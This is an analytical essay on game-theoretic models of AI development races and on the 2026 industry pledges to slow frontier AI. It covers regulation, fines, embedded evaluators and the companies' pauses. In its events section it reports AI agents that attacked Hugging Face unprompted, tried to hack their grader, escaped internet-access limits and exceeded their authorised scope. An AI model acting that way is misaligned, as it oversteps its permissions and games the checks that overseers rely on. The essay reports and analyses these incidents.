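There is a good argument for conditional safety promises. A developer that is careful only while its rival is careful can still threaten to race if the rival does, and that threat makes cooperation stable in a repeated game. If the developer promised to be careful whatever happened, its rival could race in every round without provoking a response.

Anthropic's stated argument is mostly about what would happen if a responsible company fell behind, and less about giving its rivals an incentive. This argument works only if the company is more responsible than the ones that would overtake it. Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and if several do, they can all use it to justify not pausing.

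The clauses also differ in what they require when a company doesn't know what its competitors are doing. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it has confirmed that another company has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Anthropic's second condition requires a delay only once there is strong evidence that every leading competitor is careful, so it requires none under uncertainty. Two companies that both used Anthropic's condition could therefore end up in the bad outcome of the assurance game, racing even though each was willing to slow down.

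Anthropic plans to maintain some safeguards whatever other developers do, such as its existing protections against the misuse of models to make biological weapons. It also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If rivals did the same, the evidence that Anthropic's conditions require would be easier to find.

Under either rule, one careless company is enough to release the others. Suppose a developer has five serious rivals, each with an 80% chance of taking adequate precautions, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. In the other 67% of cases, OpenAI may be able to relax its requirements, and Anthropic has no duty to match the careful rivals. OpenAI's rule does require it to stay above the careless company's level. But if every company followed that rule, the others would still only have to stay above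 the level of the least careful one.

Mistakes add to the difficulty. If two careful companies review each other every quarter, and each has a 5% chance per review of wrongly concluding that the other has become careless, the chance that neither makes this mistake in ten quarters is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. Honest errors alone would probably end their cooperation within two and a half years, unless they had some way to recover from them. Anthropic accepts that in many cases "we will not have enough information" to know which situation applies, and says it will use its best judgement, though it could lose customers if it decides to delay.

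I think conditional promises are defensible in principle, but the current ones are too easy to escape. An AI company has to estimate its rivals' precautions, and it decides for itself whether that estimate releases it from its promise. OpenAI's requirement to announce an adjustment is an improvement because outsiders can dispute the claim. It would be better if someone other than the companies decided whether the condition holds. The 2026 accord could have appointed a common auditor to do this.

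### When a promise becomes law

Anthropic itself writes that third-party governance of all the relevant developers is probably the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments when they were announced, but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

Unlike a pledge, a law also binds competitors, so a company that complies has less reason to fear that they will exploit its compliance. A company can also rewrite its own pledge, whereas it would have to persuade someone else to move a legal deadline. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished a set of tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy, and its next policy extended the limit to six months. There were sensible reasons for the extension, since the short interval led to rushed tests, and few companies report their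 own lapses so openly.

A fine's deterrent effect depends on its size and the chance of being caught. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

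A company with annual sales of 20 billion, in dollars or euros, might gain 100 million by skipping a required safety measure. The maximum EU fine would be 600 million, so the company would lose on average if the chance of being caught and fined that much were above one in six. A fine of 3 million under New York's law would not outweigh the gain even if detection were certain, so that law would have to work mainly through publicity or executives' reluctance to break the law.

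Audits are a way to detect defection, and Illinois's SB 315 makes them a legal requirement. Under the White House accord, a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can replace the auditor or withdraw from the accord, and will lose only reputation. A legal requirement rules out withdrawal, but it doesn't by itself make the audit effective, as the chemical industry's experience with certification suggests.

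The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026, so it has had little time to use that power. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). None of the White House accord's deadlines had arrived when its signatories met officials on 3 December, and a company would face no legal penalty for missing one.

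California's SB 53 makes a company's own policy enforceable, so the company can't quietly ignore it. The company can still weaken the policy if it publishes and explains the change. If SB 53 had applied to Anthropic's original pledge, Anthropic would have had to honour it while it stood, but could still have replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026.

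## A model of two rival developers who could both slow down

Formal models of AI races help show when conditional safety promises could work. The early models mainly explain why competing developers take too many risks. A newer one, from September 2026, is about when two profit-maximising firms would slow down together without a government forcing them to.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

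A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to a rival, where *e* stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, so when *µ* is large, skill decides the race and dropping precautions matters less.

The danger depends on what the teams know when they choose. With *µ* = 1.5, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

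| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More knowledge usually increases the risk of disaster because a team learns how much caution it must give up to win. When everyone knows everything and *e* = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead takes an 80% risk of disaster. Two teams that don't know how they compare both choose a safety level of 0.75.

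There are exceptions. In the bottom row of the table, sharing all the information is slightly safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Adding teams can also lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

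Each team in this model chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to another team's choice, so the model leaves out the main reason for making a conditional promise.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

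The more capable firm sets the frontier. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, which stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. At a constant hazard of 0.9, for example, the chance of getting through one unit of time without a disaster is *e*<sup>−0.9</sup>, or about 41%. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because its existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

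Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profit at the rate

$$\pi = e^{\alpha A - \beta B}, \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0$$

A firm's profit rises with its own progress (*α*) and falls with its rival's (*β*). Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. The firms discount future profit at a rate *r*, which is larger than *α* − *β*.

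Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the racing plan, both firms always develop at full speed. Under the pacing plan, firms that are tied at the safety threshold both advance at speed *g* and stay at the threshold. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader chooses whether to wait for it or keep racing. A leader that waits gives up its lead, which is a drawback of pacing for that firm.

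For two firms that start tied on the threshold, the value of each plan, as a multiple of the initial rate of profit, is

$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} \;\text{ (both pace)}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda} \;\text{ (both race)}$$

where *λ* is a constant hazard. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

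### When the firms can pace together

A plan is an equilibrium here if neither firm could gain by departing from it, whatever the two capabilities and the safety threshold are. The paper's first theorem sorts the possibilities by effective hazard.

| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing from a tie on the threshold is not |
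| From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in every situation is not |

The two cutoffs measure how much profit growth a firm loses by slowing down. If both firms slow from 1 to *g*, each firm's profit growth rate falls by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because each loses some of its own progress but also suffers less from its rival's. If only one firm slows, its growth rate falls by (1 − *g*)*α*. In the middle band between them, the danger is high enough to justify both firms slowing down together but too low to justify one slowing down alone.

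Take *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, and joint pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.400. At a hazard of 0.9, joint racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345, so both firms would be better off pacing. Now suppose that each firm had to choose one speed for ever, starting from a tie. The same payoff formula then gives:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing pays | 0.400 | 0.256 |
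| Racing pays | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the firms in the model can respond to each other. A firm that starts racing can expect its rival to race too, so it gets 0.345 instead of 0.417 and would do better to keep pacing. The threat of this response turns the dilemma into an assurance game, as repetition did in the token game. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, a grim trigger is enough to sustain pacing whenever joint pacing gives the firms at least as much as joint racing.

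Whether slowing down first is worthwhile for the leader depends on how it expects its rival to respond. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is again 0.9 and the leader starts on the safety threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. It considers slowing to speed *g* until the rival catches up. Racing from the start gives the leader a payoff of 0.3448. Slowing down gives it 0.3396 if the rival goes on racing, but about 0.370 if the rival joins it in pacing. The loss from slowing alone is small in this example because the lead is small, but a leader that expects no response still won't slow down.

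Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains from slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, because slowing keeps the frontier at a safe level until the rival catches up. A firm tied with a racing rival can't do this, because if it slows, the rival takes over the frontier and the danger is the same as before. In a version of the model with hidden progress, Fudenberg and Koh show that if two tied firms both plan to race, neither gains by changing its own plan, however high the hazard. Greater danger therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, but it doesn't guarantee that the firms will start pacing.

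### What the firms leave out of their calculation

At a constant hazard of 0.4, the firms earn 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing. They therefore prefer to race, even though disaster is certain to strike eventually if they race for ever, after 2.5 time units on average. This is because the model counts only the firms' own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be more attractive if the firms also took everyone else's losses into account. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, better coordination between the firms wouldn't help the public, because the firms prefer to race.

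Cooperation between firms can also be dangerous in the middle band. If *r* + *λ* is less than *α*, both firms can do better by taking turns to race than by pacing. Each accepts the risk from the other's turn in exchange for a turn of its own. This can't happen with *r* = 3 and *α* = 2, but more patient firms might prefer taking turns to staying on the safety threshold.

Faster safety progress favours pacing because racing then gains less ground. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 is well above both. A higher hazard also favours pacing, as does patience when the hazard rises with distance, because a patient firm cares more about the danger it will face later in the race.

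The firms also have to slow down early. If they are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and during the pause they earn no growth and are still in danger. At a hazard of 0.9, the paper's formulas imply that two tied firms prefer pausing to racing only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold. Two firms that race from the threshold pass that point in about 0.12 time units. After that, each would rather keep racing than pause, even if it were certain that the other would pause too.

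### Hidden progress

A developer usually has models that the public hasn't seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by supposing that new capability stays internal for a lag *L* before it becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can therefore race for a time *L* before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps when the rival starts racing too.

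With a constant hazard, the value of this deviation is

$$B(L) = \int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda)s}\,ds \;+\; e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda)s}\,ds$$

The first integral covers the period when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. In the middle band, provided that the hazard always stays below (1 − *g*)*α*, the firms can sustain pacing only if *B*(*L*) is no more than *P*. With the same numbers as before and a hazard of 0.9, the formula becomes

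$$B(L) = \frac{1}{2.4} - e^{-2.4L}\left(\frac{1}{2.4} - \frac{1}{2.9}\right)$$

At *L* = 0 this is 0.345, the value of joint racing. As the lag grows, the value approaches 0.417, the value of racing against a rival that never notices. It equals the pacing value of 0.400 when *e*<sup>−2.4*L*</sup> = 0.232, or *L* ≈ 0.61. The paper gives its formula only in general form, and the lags below are calculated from it.

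| Constant hazard | Joint racing pays | Joint pacing pays | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Any |

The tolerable lag is short when the danger is only moderate. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing is worth 4% more than racing, so even a small secret lead can tempt a firm. At 0.9, a firm that races unseen for 0.61 time units gains a lead of 0.30 and from then on earns about 36% more than if its rival had kept up. At 1.2, racing past the threshold is so dangerous that a firm won't do it even if its rival will never find out.

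The tolerable lag increases with patience, as it did in the repeated token game. At a hazard of 0.9, reducing *r* to 2 raises the limit from 0.61 to 0.98, while increasing *r* to 5 lowers it to 0.35.

These lags are in the model's time units, which have no fixed length. If one unit is a year, *r* = 3 means that the firms value next year's profit at 5% of this year's, and a hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster each year. If one unit is a decade, the firms discount at 30% a year, and the tolerable lag is about six years at a hazard of 9% a year but under eleven months at 6%. Nobody has estimated the model's parameters for real AI companies, so its useful result is the direction of the effect.

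Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. For example, a company could host an embedded evaluator, an outside expert who follows research inside the company. This would help only if the rival learned what the evaluator saw, so an evaluator who reported only to the company's own board would not change *L*.

This version also assumes that hidden models are harmless until deployment, which is doubtful because several developers disclosed in 2026 that models had reached outside systems during tests. If internal models are dangerous, a firm that races in secret starts taking risks earlier, which makes cheating less attractive to it. But cheating is then worse for everyone else, because the danger begins before anyone outside the firm can see it.

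### Why transparency can help or hurt

Armstrong and colleagues (2013) find that more information usually raises the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that it helps firms cooperate. The two results concern different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and therefore how close the race is, but never see a rival's safety choice in time to respond to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees whether its rival has kept to the agreed speed, and can start racing if it hasn't. Learning about a rival's capability is useful in this model because it shows whether the rival has kept to that speed.

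For real companies, information about whether a rival has kept its promise is hard to separate from information about how capable its models are. A report that a rival has trained a much stronger model could expose a broken promise, but it could also frighten a company that had made no agreement into testing less. Transparency is therefore more likely to help once the companies have agreed what they will do with the information.

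Even news about conduct can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model, studies two firms that race at a fixed speed until they stop, and can't restart. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both have stopped. Each firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. It also can't rule out that the rival is irrational and will never stop.

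Rational firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed moment without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. The sooner a firm can find out that its rival has stopped, the more attractive it is to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But faster news also makes an agreement to stop together harder to keep. Each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, although neither will stop if both do this. The sooner that proof would arrive, the less a firm expects to lose by waiting for it.

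In the model's numerical example, a firm puts the probability that its rival is rational at about 8% (odds of 0.09). Firms will stop at such low odds only because a safe stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. When the average delay is a little over 2.3 time units, stopping together is an equilibrium. When it is between about 2.3 and 0.56, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below 0.56. A modest improvement in monitoring, which shortens the delay, can therefore destroy cooperation that a larger improvement would restore.

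This problem depends heavily on firms doubting that their rival is rational and being unable to restart. The same paper finds that without this doubt, faster news reduces how far the firms overshoot. In the September model, a firm that slows down can speed up again, so a rival that waits for proof risks starting a race. AI companies can also resume training after a pause, so the September model is the better guide on this point. The earlier model is still a warning for agreements that rely on everyone stopping on the same day.

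### Doubts about the risk, and more than two rivals

Both firms in the September model know the hazard and exactly where the safety threshold is. Suppose that one firm instead believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. The second firm expects 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so it races. The first firm then has to choose between racing and falling behind a racer, and if the two were tied, it races too. Pacing may therefore depend as much on agreeing how to measure the danger as on detecting cheating.

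People also don't respond to these incentives as simply as the firms in the model do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Participants tended to stick with their early choices. Their unsafe choices also depended on what their opponent did and on fear of falling behind, and attitudes to risk alone did not explain them. This fits the idea that racing can start from mistrust, though researchers who study companies would want to see the same behaviour in boardrooms before relying on the result.

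A third firm makes pacing harder because the hazard depends on whoever is furthest ahead, so one firm that insists on racing cancels the safety benefit of the others' restraint. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models more than two firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed, and the risk of disaster once someone succeeds rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, has a negative expected value for them. Mergers can improve matters in some versions of this model, but so can a cautious public developer, even though it adds a competitor.

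Rivals may also differ in ability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, models two states that each choose once between pausing and racing. Pausing carries no risk of catastrophe, but if a state races and wins, the risk is 15%, a figure loosely based on expert surveys. The formulas give thresholds for the severity of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely.

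Both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, assuming that they are evenly matched, that the winner takes everything and that success depends closely on capability. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each wants to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. If chance plays a larger part in who wins, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives a less reliable advantage.

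Another problem arises when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races because that is its best chance of overtaking, and the leader's chance of winning falls to 62%. In the September model, the laggard also races while the leader waits, but then joins the leader in pacing. A one-off game can't include that later cooperation, so it may make leaders look more exploitable than they are.

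The preprint argues that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than critics claim, because concern about losing control of AI is rising. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for one. In the model, self-interest doesn't always favour racing, but polls and declarations can't show that governments' fear has passed any particular threshold. The model also assumes that a state that pauses eliminates its own risk completely, which may make pausing look better than it is.

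### Who suffers from a disaster

The September model's results all depend on a disaster hurting both firms. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race in which a careless developer may suffer a disaster that wipes out only its own gains. Careful developers spend more and move more slowly, but each developer has a private reason to be careful, much like a drug company that has to pay for its own unsafe products. A developer in this race can avoid the risk by itself, whereas a firm in the September model remains exposed to its rival's carelessness.

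Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a shared disaster doesn't deter anyone once the race has begun. Suppose the first developer to deploy wins a prize of 10 unless deployment causes a disaster, which has a 10% chance of happening and would make each developer lose 1,000. If your rival is certain to deploy when you don't, waiting is worth −100 to you, and deploying first is worth 0.9 × 10 − 100, or −91. Deploying is better by 9, and would still be better by 9 if the loss were a million, because you face the same risk of disaster either way.

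Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which developers deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. He also concludes that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the prize for winning stays the same.

This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that more danger makes cooperation easier, but Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. If the rival in the numerical example would instead hold back as long as you did, waiting would be worth 0 rather than −100, and you would wait. Tan contrasts his model with an earlier one from RAND researchers, in which a severe enough disaster makes mutual restraint stable. His result closely resembles the tied race in the September model, where slowing down while the rival keeps racing leaves the danger unchanged.

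The dispute is therefore mostly about whether one developer's restraint can change another's behaviour. If companies watch each other and can adjust their speed over several years, there is a good chance that when one slows down, its rival will slow down too. In the last weeks before a decisive breakthrough, a rival may have no time to respond, so Tan's assumption becomes more plausible.

Tan's remedies work even if a developer slows down and its rival doesn't. One is to make the developer that deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, so that it again bears a cost for doing so. The other is to share the prize, so that a developer loses less by coming second. No company could pay for the worst disasters, but Tan argues that liability for smaller ones also discourages deployments that could cause larger ones, because a developer can't tell in advance whether a failure will be survivable.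 This is reasonable, but only if the developer has enough money to pay for the smaller disasters.

### Who pays for safety progress

In the September model, the safety threshold moves without either firm paying for it, but in practice someone has to do the research. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.6 while the firms in the example were pacing, joint pacing would be worth 0.417 instead of 0.400 to each firm, a gain of about 4%. A research project that cost 6% of one firm's value would bring the pair a combined gain of about 8% of that value, but neither firm would pay for it alone because its own gain would be only about 4%. Firms that had solved the problem of pacing would therefore still face a free-rider problem over the research that lets them go faster.

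Pacing might also slow safety research. Anthropic has argued that a company that pauses alone loses the ability to study the most capable models. If the same is true of the whole industry, *g* would fall when everyone slowed down. With a constant hazard of 0.9, joint pacing still leaves the firms better off than joint racing as long as safety advances at more than 0.1, a fifth of its original speed. At a hazard of 0.6, safety has to advance at more than 0.4. This objection to pacing is therefore strongest when the danger is moderate, which is also when hidden progress most undermines cooperation.

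## The 2026 pledges to slow frontier AI development

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work and called for rules that would make their rivals do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such restraint lasts only if companies can see each other's progress soon enough and expect each other to respond. Events in those months provide the first, incomplete evidence of whether real companies meet those conditions.

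### From the Hugging Face break-in to Amodei's first essay

In July, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to attack it. The damage was small, but the agents had worked together and also tried to hack the program that graded them.

Later that month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

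John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others do too. Common knowledge helps in an assurance game but much less in a prisoner's dilemma. Signing also requires little of the signatory and does not bind their employer.

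OpenAI responded to the break-in by stopping part of its training. On 18 August it said it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got round the limits on its internet access, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

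Between the two pauses, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that he feared a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as those in July, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, much as the owners of American nuclear plants reasoned after Three Mile Island.

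Amodei did not propose to stop training. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to make models reliably do what their developers intend. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
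3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and Elon Musk of xAI supported the idea, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already publicly supported the ability to slow down, according to Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the employees' statement. Jensen Huang disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. He runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train their models on.

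A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further than Altman. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Outlook Business' *openai scientist warns ai could outpace human control calls for slowdowns* reports that he expected and hoped for more voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared standards.

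### The announcements of 30 November

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes Anthropic's actions since September and proposes principles for a law. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

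Anthropic said it needed the delay to protect its model's weights and improve its alignment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, no safety incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.

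A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor the model.

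OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In an assurance game, that doubt can be enough to start a race.

OpenAI proposes to compare progress mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. But models divide text into pieces differently, and laboratories can test on different text. Pachocki conceded that the figures are hard to compare and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code that outsiders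 can't check. If passing a threshold brought extra duties, a developer would also have a reason to make its model look worse than it is.

Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. The larger disagreement is about who enforces the limits. He wants government agencies or licensed third parties to test models and to have the power to block their training or deployment. In its statement, OpenAI calls for shared standards but doesn't name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty for ignoring them.

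### What the restraint cost, and who could see it

A company that holds back gives its rivals a reason to cooperate only if they believe it has done so. The main steps for slowing development differ a good deal in how much a company gives up by taking them and how easily an outsider could check them.

| Step | Cost to the company | Could outsiders see it? | Stated trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Only through its own announcement | The Hugging Face break-in |
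| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | "Real", but OpenAI gives no figure | Only through its own announcement | Agents escaping their restrictions |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new flagship model | Yes, because customers did not get it | Internal safety tests |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | At least six weeks, partly made up | Not without access to the company | No incident |
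| Anthropic introduces a 14-day wait | Probably small so far | Not without access to the company | No incident |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Delayed sales | Yes, because customers do not get them | Poor detection of misuse |

OpenAI mostly acted after its own agents had misbehaved, and Anthropic describes its delay as a precaution. Restraint after an accident is useful, but it can stop once the company thinks it has fixed the problem. A conditional cooperator would hold back because others were doing so, but none of the companies' stated reasons is that a rival had slowed down first. The closest is Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators, which concerns openness and does not commit OpenAI to any particular speed.

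Companies kept releasing models throughout. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is also hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases show that competition for customers had not eased. They are weaker evidence about the pace of development, because a company that slowed down in November could still release models it had trained in the summer.

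Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks would be about half its lead. The Tech Trenches post replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. It also points out that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months earlier in the year. Amodei later wrote that holding it back had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

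The timing also made critics suspicious. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay. The company had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, when it listed it as a risk in its prospectus for investors. According to the Tech Trenches post, Anthropic described the same delay to two audiences, warning investors about it before the listing and using it to claim leadership on safety afterwards.

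The prospectus also makes the delay more believable, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. The post's author accepts on this basis that Anthropic probably did delay something. The share price rose 16% on the day the essay came out, but a large index provider also added the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, and a broker began recommending it. The rise therefore can't show that investors rewarded the delay, though it suggests that the delay didn't worry them much.

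If restraint benefits the company that practises it, the company can sustain it with less cooperation from rivals. Amodei thinks this is sometimes the case. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. The practice gives a careful company a private benefit, better recruits, which its rivals can't get without copying it.

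The mechanism probably works best for practices that are visible and require fairly few resources. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to raise other developers' standards, which also speeds those developers up. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he would not be reassured if the whole industry met them.

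### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator could check the delays that outsiders can't see. In a pacing agreement, the evaluator would know what the company had promised, see when training runs start and what the newest models are doing, and report any breach to the company's rivals, who would then learn of it sooner.

Anthropic put the idea into practice on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute these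 without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works on narrow questions and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared for their trade secrets.

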